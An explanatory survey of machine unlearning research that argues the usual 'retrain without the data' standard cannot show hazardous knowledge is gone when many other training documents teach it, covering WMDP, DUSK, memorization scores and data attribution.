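# Judging whether hazardous knowledge has been removed from an AI model when many sources teach it

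## How removal is judged by comparison with a retrained model

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove information from a trained model, such as one person's medical record, a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Researchers usually judge the result by asking whether the model now behaves as it would have if its developer had never trained it on the unwanted data.

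Suppose a developer has a language model that can answer questions about dangerous virology. The developer deletes a few thousand papers on the subject from the training data and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model can still answer the questions, because textbooks, review articles and lecture notes that stayed in the data cover the same material. This removal is perfect by the usual definition, which requires other removal methods to produce a model that matches one retrained without the deleted data.

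*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case with CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it without unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. The character appeared in the training data only in people's personal photographs, but the model can still draw him on request.

### Forget set, retain set, and two places to intervene

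A language model learns by predicting text. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behavior, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole collection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on roughly 410 million web documents, then on a smaller and more selective batch. All of those documents adjust the same parameters. Two documents that state the same fact tend to change them in similar ways, and nothing in the finished model records which document caused which change. So, as Bogen and colleagues stress, nobody can look up a document inside a model and delete it like a row in a database.

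The training examples that someone names for removal make up the forget set. Everything else in the training data is the retain set.

A developer can act before or after training. Data filtering removes unwanted documents before training, so the resulting model automatically matches the "never trained on it" comparison, at least for the documents the filter caught. This requires a full training run. O'Brien and colleagues did theirs under a computing contract worth $476,000, and their models are small. Anyone who doesn't control the original training can't use filtering.

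From here on, unlearning means changing a model that has already been trained. Two methods are common in work on hazardous knowledge. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous text while keeping them steady on harmless text. Circuit breaking trains small add-on sets of weights that turn the activations on harmful examples at right angles to their original direction, while preserving the activations on harmless examples.

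### The formal standard

Let D be the full training data, S the forget set, and A the training algorithm, meaning the whole recipe that turns a dataset into a model. A(D) is the original model, and A(D ∖ S) is the model that the same recipe produces from D without S. An unlearning algorithm U takes the original model, the forget set and the full training data, and returns an altered model, U(A(D), S, D). Under the retrain standard, this altered model should match A(D ∖ S).

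"Match" needs a definition too. The common one comes from Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, and takes its form from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, write it as two inequalities that must hold for every dataset D, every forget set S and every set R of possible models:

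Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr is a probability over the random choices in training and unlearning. R can be any group of models, such as all those that answer a certain question correctly. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small additional difference. If both are zero, retraining and unlearning must produce models in any given group with equal probability.

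The condition applies in both directions, so it can require an unlearned model to keep hazardous knowledge. Suppose 90% of retrained models would answer a dangerous question correctly because the retain set teaches the answer. Let R be the set of models that get it wrong, and take ε = 0.1, which makes e^ε about 1.105, and δ = 0.01. Retraining produces a model in R 10% of the time, so unlearning may do so at most 1.105 × 10% + 1% of the time, or about 12%. At least 88% of unlearned models must therefore answer the question correctly, and a method that erased the knowledge would fail the standard.

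Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the same point with a drawing of a dataset of shapes, in which the forget set holds one star and two circles. A model retrained without those three still classifies the two circles correctly, because several other circles remain in the data. It gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. The standard therefore requires removing only the knowledge that the model would lack without the forget set.

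### Why the target is a spread of models

The inequalities compare probabilities because retraining has no single result. Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in a random order, so a different random seed produces a slightly different model, which may answer some questions differently. A(D ∖ S) therefore stands for a distribution of models. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which entrants had to produce 512 unlearned models. The organizers compared these with 512 retrained models that they had kept secret. All of them were small image classifiers. Nobody is going to retrain a frontier language model 512 times, so for such models people mostly reason about the target without ever seeing it.

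*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) shows that checking for a good fit to the retain set cannot replace comparison with a retrained model when the model has enough parameters to fit all of its training data. The original model already fits the retain set perfectly, so it would pass unchanged, with the forget set still learned. The paper therefore also requires the unlearned model to be the simplest of all the models that fit the retain set.

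For language models, it is also hard to know what behavior an unlearned model should imitate without actually retraining one. Liu asks, for example, how a model should describe Joe Biden, if not as a politician. A retrained model might answer "I don't know", guess at random or be confidently wrong.

### From deleted records to dangerous knowledge

Comparison with a retrained model has been the standard for about as long as the field has been called machine unlearning. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) wanted computer systems that could forget a piece of data and everything derived from it. Their reasons included privacy and security. For example, attackers can slip doctored samples into a malware detector's training data, which the operator then needs to remove. Retraining one such detector took over a day, while Cao and Yang's method took less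 than a second.

To check that the shortcut had worked, they measured "completeness", the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same prediction. The score depends only on this agreement, whether or not the prediction is correct, and that has remained true of the standard ever since. They also noticed the problem of randomness and handled it leniently, by accepting an unlearned system that agrees with any one of the possible retrained systems.

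Much of the motive came from European privacy law. Cao and Yang cite the "right to be forgotten" ruling by the European Union's highest court, under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. Article 17 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) then gave people the right to have an organization erase their personal data "without undue delay" on grounds such as withdrawn consent, with exceptions including some scientific research. The article does not mention trained models. Machine learning researchers have often read it as covering them, but Bogen and colleagues note that this is still very much up for debate.

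Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, which stores medical and genetic records from half a million volunteers. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data. The paper gives the first definition of deletion that suits randomized training. After record i is deleted, the resulting model must have exactly the same distribution as one trained on the other n − 1 records. In a looser version, the two distributions need only be close. Neel and colleagues adopted the looser version for the ε and δ condition above and extended it to sequences of additions and deletions. They also distinguished a requirement that covers everything the system stores from a weaker one that covers only the models it publishes.

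Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of deletion guarantees little. Even an algorithm that prints its entire dataset could meet it, by printing everything except the deleted record after a request. That may be enough for someone who wants their own record removed, but it is a poor guarantee when the concern is what the remaining records teach in combination.

The definition is nonetheless still in use. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces the field's goal to Cao and Yang and describes later work as the pursuit of a "perfect retraining" ideal. Meanwhile, people have come to want more kinds of things removed. In 2024, Liu sorted the motives into two groups, taking back access to data that somebody has a claim on and correcting a model that has learned something bad, including dangerous knowledge. The same year, in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li,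 Pan and colleagues applied unlearning to knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They observed that most earlier methods had erased specific samples or facts, whereas their own aim was to remove entire domains of knowledge.

The vocabulary of unlearning carried over from privacy to dangerous knowledge more easily than its definition did, and Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the one name now covers two different goals. In a privacy case, the request specifies the forget set, which is a particular person's data. For dangerous knowledge, somebody has to assemble a forget set, usually from papers that represent the topic. Developers often start from a large model whose training data they can't inspect, so the forget set may not have been in the training data at all, as Triantafillou and colleagues note in a footnote. In that case the standard, taken literally, is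 absurd, because it counts leaving the model alone as success. If nothing in the forget set S is in the training data D, removing S from D changes nothing, and the retrained model is just another run of the original training process.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge by proxy

Li and colleagues instead judged removal by test scores. They wanted a model to do worse on questions about hazardous topics while keeping its scores on general ones. Publishing truly dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be hazardous, so they built a proxy test from material safe enough to publish. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question covers a precursor to the hazardous knowledge, something closely related to it, or one component of it.

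Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. The inference from a low score depends on how good the stand-ins are and on whether the score reflects knowledge.

The second condition is less certain than it seems. WMDP-Bio, the biology part, offers four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models given the answer options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed blindly and independently.

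O'Brien and colleagues' model, which was trained on unfiltered data and does read the questions, scored 53% on the full test, only seven points better than the longest-answer rule. It scored 73% on the 405 guessable questions and 43% on the other 868. A developer who unlearns a topic and then sees a score of 45% on the full test can't tell from that number whether the model still knows any virology or is just good at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues use the 868 questions as a separate "robust" version of the test.

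They also changed the format to cloze, in which the model gets the question without the options. The software calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers separately as a continuation, corrects for length, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, and dropping 197 of them leaves 1,076. This is a stricter test of knowledge because the model can't compare the options or spot the odd one out, and the length correction removes much of the reward for long answers. Phrasing could presumably still affect some of the model's choices.

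A cloze test's strictness is a weakness when the test is used to certify a removal. A good score is strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, but a poor score is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a model may pick the correct answer from four options and still assign its exact wording a low probability when the options aren't shown. O'Brien and colleagues report both cloze and multiple-choice results, and anyone setting a removal standard has reason to ask for both.

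## Decide what the removal is for

Suppose a hospital trains a language model on patient records, and one patient later withdraws hers. The hospital retrains the model without it. The new model can still state that smoking causes lung cancer, because thousands of other records support that conclusion. The patient has no reason to object, since her claim was over her own record and the new model learned nothing from it. If the surviving fact were a step in making a dangerous virus, the retrain standard would still count the removal as a success. That would be wrong, because an attacker can use the fact no matter which document it came from.

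### When the request concerns somebody's data

If the complaint is that a company used someone's personal data without consent, removing the data and retraining the model may be all the company owes that person, according to Bogen and colleagues. It may not matter that the model can still make inferences about the person, provided the company had proper consent for the data behind those inferences.

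Some privacy researchers have built this idea into their definitions. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes one called deletion-as-control, which compares two worlds. In the real world, Alice gives a company her data and later asks the company to delete it. In the hypothetical world, she never gives the company her data, but everyone except the company behaves as if she had. The company's internal state should be about the same in both worlds, and perfect retraining meets this condition. Because other people behave identically in both worlds, the company can keep what they contributed, even where it repeats Alice's data. If Bob quoted Alice's post in one of his own, the company may keep Bob's post.

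Copyright is similar, at least for facts. US law protects how a work expresses something, but not the facts or ideas in it. A newspaper can object when a model reproduces its report of an earthquake, but it has no claim over the fact that the earthquake happened.

The fit isn't perfect even here. Somebody has to decide what belongs in the forget set, and Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete one person's images should cover family photographs, or pictures where the person is only in the background. A model that never saw someone's medical record may still infer their illness from the records of similar people and a few details in the prompt. California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. Some requests are meant to limit what other people can look up. In 2019, the EU's highest court required Google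 to hide certain search results from people in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

In the copyright case, retraining can honor a request to take out a particular file, but it is a poor way to find out whether somebody's work influenced the model. Suppose an artist sues because a model's output looks too much like her drawing. The developer retrains without the drawing, gets a similar output, and argues that her work can't have been the cause. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". The training data may contain other copies of the drawing, or works derived from it, so her work may still have shaped the output. A changed output wouldn't be good evidence for the artist either, because random variation between training runs can also change it.

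### DUSK, where keeping shared facts is correct

The clearest case for the retrain standard comes from DUSK, a benchmark Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built for forget sets that overlap with the rest of the data. In their example, a newspaper and Wikipedia both describe an earthquake in Tokyo, in different words. If the newspaper's article has to be removed, the model should lose the article's wording and anything only the article reported, but it should still know about the earthquake.

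To test this with facts no model could already have learned, they had GPT-4 invent 120 professors, with 20 questions and answers about each one's birthplace, department, hobby and so on. They wrote up the professors in five documents, each in its own style, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty of the profiles appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 of the other 60 that appear nowhere else.

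Jeung and colleagues further trained an existing model, Llama-3-8B, on all five documents, then tried to remove the first document with nine unlearning methods. They also trained a second copy of Llama-3-8B on only the other four documents. This retrained model took little compute because they only had to repeat the last stage of training.

Their seven measures cover:

- exact wording from the deleted document
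- facts found only in that document
- facts that all five documents share
- facts found only in one of the remaining documents
- general ability, averaged over six standard tests
- traces of the deleted text that a statistical test can pick up
- changes in how the model treats the remaining text, by the same kind of test

For the three kinds of fact, the score is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for four of the nine methods:

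| Model | Only in deleted document | In all five | Only in a remaining document | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, making its text less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as answers the model should avoid. Task arithmetic for unlearning (TAU) uses gradient ascent on the most strongly memorized samples, then subtracts the parameter change produced by training on the deleted document.

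Retraining removed almost all the facts that only the deleted document contained and left the shared facts almost intact. None of the nine methods came close. Gradient ascent removed the most, but the resulting model still scored more than four times as high as the retrained model on the deleted facts, and it lost about half of the shared ones. Most methods did suppress the document's exact wording. Eight of the nine methods lost a larger share of the shared facts than of the facts unique to the remaining documents, while with RMU the two losses were about equal.

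Jeung and colleagues stopped each method at the first pass through the data where its score on the remaining documents' own facts fell below 70, so every method had done some damage by the time they measured it. This makes the methods look worse, so the scores are better for comparing trade-offs than for judging how little damage a method could do.

In DUSK, losing the shared facts counts as an error because four documents that nobody asked to delete still contain them. But if the 60 shared profiles were hazardous, the retrained model, which DUSK treats as the ideal, would still score 98.3 on questions about them. Of the nine methods, TAU would rank best on those profiles and RMU worst, although Li and colleagues designed RMU for hazardous knowledge.

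A developer worried about hazards would try to name all five documents, which DUSK doesn't test. The scores suggest that missing a single one could spoil the removal, because the original model reached 83.8 on facts that it could have learned from only one document. (It went through each document five times in a small collection, so a single web page in a huge training run would probably leave a much weaker trace.)

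### Untraining and whole-concept removal

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that these are two different problems, and they draw the distinction from statistics. Training means reducing a model's error on a finite dataset, while learning means reducing its expected error on the whole distribution the dataset came from, including examples the model has never seen. They want a matching pair of terms for removal.

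Untraining, in their terms, reverses the training on the forget set S. Its target is A(D ∖ S), so it is the retrain standard under another name. For what they call unlearning, they define a larger set, S_full, which contains every example in the training data that captures some behavior or concept B. The forget set S is then a sample from S_full, and the target is

A(D ∖ S_full)

From here on, whole-concept removal means matching a model that was never trained on any example of the concept, including examples nobody named for removal. Unlearning keeps its broad sense of any change to a trained model that makes it lose something.

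Under this definition, a method that receives only S must generalize from those examples to all other examples of the concept, much as a model generalizes from its training data. If S already contains every example, the two targets are the same.

In their drawing of shapes, the model gets only the star in the forget set wrong after untraining. After whole-concept removal, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still classifies the other shapes correctly. The drawing assumes that a model with no experience of circles or stars would fail on all of them. A real model might classify some of them correctly by generalizing from other shapes, and whole-concept removal would then leave that ability in place.

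#### When untraining means doing nothing

How much untraining has to change depends on how far the model relies on the examples in S. For a single example, Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorization score that Feldman proposed in 2020:

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], f ~ A(D) − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], f ~ A(D ∖ {xᵢ})

Here xᵢ is the input and yᵢ is the answer given in the training data. The first term is the chance that a model f trained on everything gives that answer, and the second is the chance for a model trained on everything except example i. A photograph of a cat mislabeled "chair" gets a high score, because no model would label it "chair" without training on that example. An example that repeats what many others teach gets a score near zero.

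DUSK gives a rough idea of the gap, although it deletes a whole document and measures word overlap instead of probability. After the deletion, the model's score fell by 78.6 points on the facts that only that document contained, and by 0.3 points on the shared ones.

If the examples in the forget set S are barely memorized and have little influence on the model's other answers, the correct way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged, because it is already close to what retraining without them would produce. Removing the whole concept using the same forget set could require drastic changes. This is awkward for hazardous knowledge, because the retrain standard requires the least change for the best-supported facts.

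Training with differential privacy limits how far the model can depend on any one record, so deleting a single record requires no change to the model, even if it knows the subject thoroughly. The guarantee weakens for larger deletions. In the simplest version, where δ is zero, a limit of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. With ε = 0.1, deleting one paper can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105. For 50 papers, kε is 5 and the limit rises to about 148, which guarantees almost nothing. So even if a developer shows that no single paper affects the model much, 50 papers together still might.

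#### Why membership tests mislead about safety

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to that text. Researchers often use these attacks to check deletions. If the attack can't distinguish a deleted medical record from records that were never in the training data, the deletion has probably worked.

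The same result can mean very little for safety. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the attack may fail on every example in the forget set while knowledge of the subject remains in the model from other examples. The attack might even succeed on those other examples, showing that the model trained on them. A developer's report that nobody can detect the 2,000 deleted virology papers therefore doesn't show whether the model's knowledge of virology was removed.

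Overlap also complicates these tests when the goal is privacy. Jeung and colleagues warn that even a perfectly deleted document shouldn't look exactly like unseen text, because it shares facts with documents that stayed. They therefore compare each result with the retrained model's. Most of the nine methods made the deleted text look less familiar than it does to the retrained model, while NPO left it looking more familiar.

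#### Where the definition runs out

Triantafillou and colleagues call their definition a sketch and admit that it may be impossible to list S_full. A sample can also stand for more than one concept. A dozen papers on one laboratory technique could represent that technique, virology, or all of biology, and each interpretation gives a different retrained model.

Some abilities may have no S_full. Their example is edge detection, which an image model can learn from many different kinds of pictures, so no natural subset of the data accounts for it. They leave such general abilities out of scope. Hazardous knowledge is sometimes almost as hard to tie to a particular subset. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all of high school chemistry would probably be far too broad.

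### Two objections to the new terms

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", which seem to draw the same distinction, don't make clear whether they describe what goes into the procedure or what comes out. In both cases, the developer gives an algorithm specific examples, and the result may be no change, the loss of those examples alone, or the loss of a whole concept. It is unclear whether the procedure still counts as "data unlearning" if nothing changed. Their own terms are more precise because each specifies a model that the result should match, though the old terms would work equally well if everyone gave them the same definitions.

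Triantafillou and colleagues think shared terms would help people carry results from one paper to the next, in reply to the other objection, that each paper can simply state its own goal. They concede that getting a large field to agree on terms is a lot of work. They discuss a finding that a model treated with NPO stops producing a target sentence but can still express the same content in other words. That is a failure if the aim was to remove the knowledge, but perhaps not if the aim was to remove the influence of one sentence. They also mention methods that worked when researchers had identified all the corrupted training data but failed badly when they had found only part of it.

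The second objection is nearly right for anyone writing a removal standard. A standard doesn't need the word "untraining" if it specifies exactly which data the comparison model must be trained without, but many papers and policies don't specify this.

### Deletion requests and rules about behavior

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar distinction but reverse the names. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for the retrain standard and call most of the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Yoon and No also worked on DUSK, so their support for the standard is unsurprising, but they defend it only for what they call dataset-defined deletion, where a request identifies particular training examples and the retrained model defines the intended result.

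They contrast this with policy-defined behavior control, where somebody has to choose what the model should and shouldn't do. If the aim is to stop help with bomb-making, does that cover only step-by-step instructions, or also the chemistry behind them? Should a model that has to "forget Stephen King" lose his biography, his novels or the films based on them? Comparison with a retrained model can't settle these questions, because they are about where to draw the boundary. Yoon and colleagues put WMDP, the proxy test for hazardous knowledge, in this category. A lower WMDP score shows that a capability has weakened, without any comparison with a retrained model.

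They also address the objection that a retrained model may still answer from duplicates, paraphrases or independent sources. They agree that it may, and say it should, because it is "using authorized data". Someone who still wants the model not to answer has a different goal and needs a different test. So even committed defenders of the retrain standard don't offer it as a measure of safety.

For ownership claims, however, the retrain standard can require more than a check on outputs would. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model. The developer could pass a test that looks only for copying by teaching the model never to repeat those solutions. But if the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, the retrain standard requires removing that improvement too, unless the model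 would have reached the same level without them. That exception is fair to the other company, which has no claim on skills the model could have picked up elsewhere, but it also lets well-documented hazardous knowledge survive.

The two papers agree that deleting named examples is a separate job from making a model safe, but they differ on how to judge the second job. Triantafillou and colleagues still compare the model with a retrained one, only with more data taken out. Yoon and colleagues treat a safety goal as a rule about behavior and judge success by whether the model follows it. In the chemistry example, suppose a developer removes every document about making toxic molecules, and the retrained model works out a formula from ordinary chemistry. Whole-concept removal has succeeded if those documents were the concept, but the model has broken a rule against supplying the formula.

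A model can satisfy a rule about behavior and still keep the hazardous knowledge. A model trained merely to refuse can pass many tests. Yoon and colleagues note that rephrasing a question or translating it into another language often brings back what a model had supposedly forgotten, and a small amount of further training can too. This matters most when a developer releases a model's parameters, because anyone can then retrain the model and the developer's output filters no longer apply.

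No removal standard controls everything that happens after release. Bogen and colleagues point out that a user can paste the missing information into the prompt and ask the model to explain it. A user who already has most of what they need may want only one harmless-looking detail. Because perfect results aren't possible, Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts.

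One request can have both purposes. A laboratory might want its paper removed from a model both because the developer had no permission to use it and because it describes a dangerous technique. Retraining the model without the paper resolves the permission problem, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the technique, since other sources may teach it.

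## Find out whether many sources support the same knowledge

Suppose 20 documents teach the same fact, and a model needs to train on any five of them to learn it. A developer deletes one document, retrains, and finds that the model still knows the fact. Deleting ten or even fifteen doesn't change the result. After sixteen deletions, only four documents are left, and the retrained model no longer knows the fact.

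This fact has redundant support, meaning that more than one source or combination of sources would be enough to teach it. Each such source or combination is a sufficient set. Here any five documents form one, so there are 15,504 sufficient sets of exactly five, and a removal works only if it takes at least one document from every set. Under the retrain standard, each of the first fifteen deletions would count as a success.

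### Why deleting one document at a time misses it

The obvious test is to take out one document and see what changes. The memorization score does this for the model's answer on the deleted example itself. Cross-influence, which Kulynych and colleagues (2025) define in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, does it for the answer on a different example. In Triantafillou and colleagues' notation, the cross-influence of example i on example j is

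xinf(A, D, i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ], f ~ A(D) − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ], f ~ A(D ∖ {xᵢ})

In the 20-document example, a model always gets the fact right whether it is trained on all 20 documents or any 19 of them. All 20 memorization scores are therefore zero, and so are all 380 cross-influences between documents. These scores add up to zero, even though deleting all 20 documents would remove the fact completely.

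A model that never learned the fact would also score zero, because both probabilities would be zero. These scores therefore mean little without the model's accuracy. A low score is a warning sign when the model knows the fact well.

Even two similar sources can cause the problem. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that two very similar images, unlike anything else in the training data, won't get high memorization scores even if the model has memorized both.

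Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how misleading the score can be. They used 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and another 500 in groups of five. Each group had one original and four near-copies, each with one word or word piece of the answer replaced. They trained a small language model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, 1,000 separate times, each time on a random half of the records. For each record, they compared the models trained on it with those that weren't.

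Training on a unique record lowered the model's error on it by 1.410 on average, against 0.495 for a record with near-copies. But the models reproduced answers more closely when the record had near-copies, scoring 0.363 against 0.070 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Ranking records by the drop in error would have put the easiest ones to extract at the bottom.

Meeus and colleagues found a better signal by looking at the influence of every record on every other. For each record, they divided the largest influence on it by the second largest. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for those with near-copies. They also tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The lowest ratio among strongly memorized images revealed a natural near-duplicate. That image's influence on itself was 0.6680, and its near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681. A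 ratio near one shows that there is at least one backup, but not how many there are.

This method works partly because each model trains on only some of the data. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) introduced the approach because retraining without each example in turn takes far too much computation. Training on subsets also helps to expose redundancy. In the 20-document example, a document makes a difference only when exactly four of the other 19 are present, which happens in 0.7% of random halves but 20% of random quarters. Smaller samples are therefore more informative here, although models trained on them are also worse at everything else.

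Redundancy can also make unlearning methods look better than they are. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers and found that most methods came closer to matching a model retrained without the forget set when the examples in that set were weakly memorized. Forgetting such examples requires little change to the model.

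### When learning is gradual

A sharp threshold at five documents is a simplification. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats fact learning as a curve of recall against the number of times a model has encountered the fact, because there may be no clear point at which the model has learned it.

Suppose instead that each document has an independent 30% chance of teaching the model the fact. With k documents left, the chance that at least one of them teaches it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

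| Documents deleted | Documents left | Sharp threshold | Smooth curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 19 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 97.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 100% | 83.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 0% | 76.0% |
| 19 | 1 | 0% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

On the smooth curve, sixteen deletions no longer remove the fact, and even one surviving document leaves a 30% chance that the model knows it. Most of the benefit comes from deleting the last few documents, which are probably the hardest to find. The first deletion now lowers the chance that the model knows the fact, but only by 0.03 percentage points. To distinguish that drop from random variation, a developer would need to train more than 60,000 models on all 20 documents and as many on 19.

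Real curves can be even flatter. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000, or roughly ten points for each tenfold increase. If deletion followed the same curve, removing 9,000 of 10,000 documents would lower its accuracy by about ten points. But these figures are averages over many questions, so individual facts could still have sharp thresholds at different document counts.

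How much a model learns from a source can jump once that source passes a certain share of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they were 30% or less of the training data, but at 40% it answered 80% of questions about them correctly. Repetition didn't compensate for a low share. With biographies at 20% of the data, a smaller model had learned almost none of them after training on each one about 3,000 times.

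Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces overall error most, so larger models have room to learn rarer material. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern. Two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far less exposure to facts than a 1-billion-parameter model before they represented those facts in a simple, nearly linear form, though three models are too few to be conclusive. A developer who tests a deletion on a small model may therefore find that the knowledge is gone, but a large model trained on the same data may still learn it.

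### Find and count the sources

The first step is to list the sources that might teach the knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues listed documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, their software counts documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

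In a sample of 300 matches, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. A count of 20 might therefore include only six or seven documents that teach the fact. The method also needs a pair of names to search for, and a hazardous procedure can rarely be reduced to two names.

A developer who can't inspect a model's training data can still benefit from counting relevant documents in public text collections. Kandpal and colleagues did this for a set of questions in five large collections and found that ranking the questions by count gave much the same order in each, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is common in one public collection is therefore probably common in the others.

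Documents in other languages should count for less, at least in small models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts recall across languages. But *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) found that little knowledge crosses between languages. In a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in one language helped recall in the other only 0.9% as much as seeing it in that other language did. At that rate, 1,000 Arabic documents would add about as much to the model's English knowledge as nine English ones. The figure was 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters, so ignoring translations would be risky when training a much larger model.

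Another way to look for sources is data attribution, which estimates how strongly each training document affected a particular answer. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how these methods perform when several documents teach the same fact. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the single value that a made-up function always returns, and varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50. For a fact with 50 documents, a method's score was the fraction of those documents that it ranked in its top 50.

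As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the score of one method, TRAK, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. EK-FAC's score fell less, from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25, an ordinary text search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, did well throughout. The invented functions had distinctive names, which made the relevant documents easy to find by matching words.

These methods have trouble partly because they average over a whole document when only a few words carry the fact. They also have trouble because the usual training signal for a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the correct next word. A model that has seen a fact in 50 documents is presumably confident about it, so the words that state the fact add little to any one document's score.

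Yu and colleagues removed the 1 − p factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the share of sources that a simple method found from 1% to 100%. Removing the factor also helped TRAK on an existing benchmark, where deleting its highest-ranked documents and retraining lowered accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% before the change. The main comparison took about 2,400 GPU-hours and covered only one-token answers and models further trained on a single task. A developer working with ordinary training data would benefit from running both a text search and an attribution method and combining the lists.

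### Delete groups of growing size

A developer who has a list of the supporting documents can delete a tenth of them, then a quarter, half and finally all, retraining the model each time and plotting its accuracy against the number left. Each point needs several training runs, because results vary with the random seed. A long flat stretch followed by a fall indicates redundant support. If accuracy still hasn't fallen when every document on the list is gone, something outside the list also supports the knowledge. Recording the probability the model assigns to the right answer, as well as whether it answers correctly, may reveal a decline earlier.

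Kandpal and colleagues chose trivia questions with different numbers of relevant documents in the training data. They deleted all of those documents, about 30% of the data, and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Accuracy barely changed on questions that had few relevant documents, because the original model was already bad at them. It fell a lot on questions that had many, even though deleting any single document would presumably have had almost no effect.

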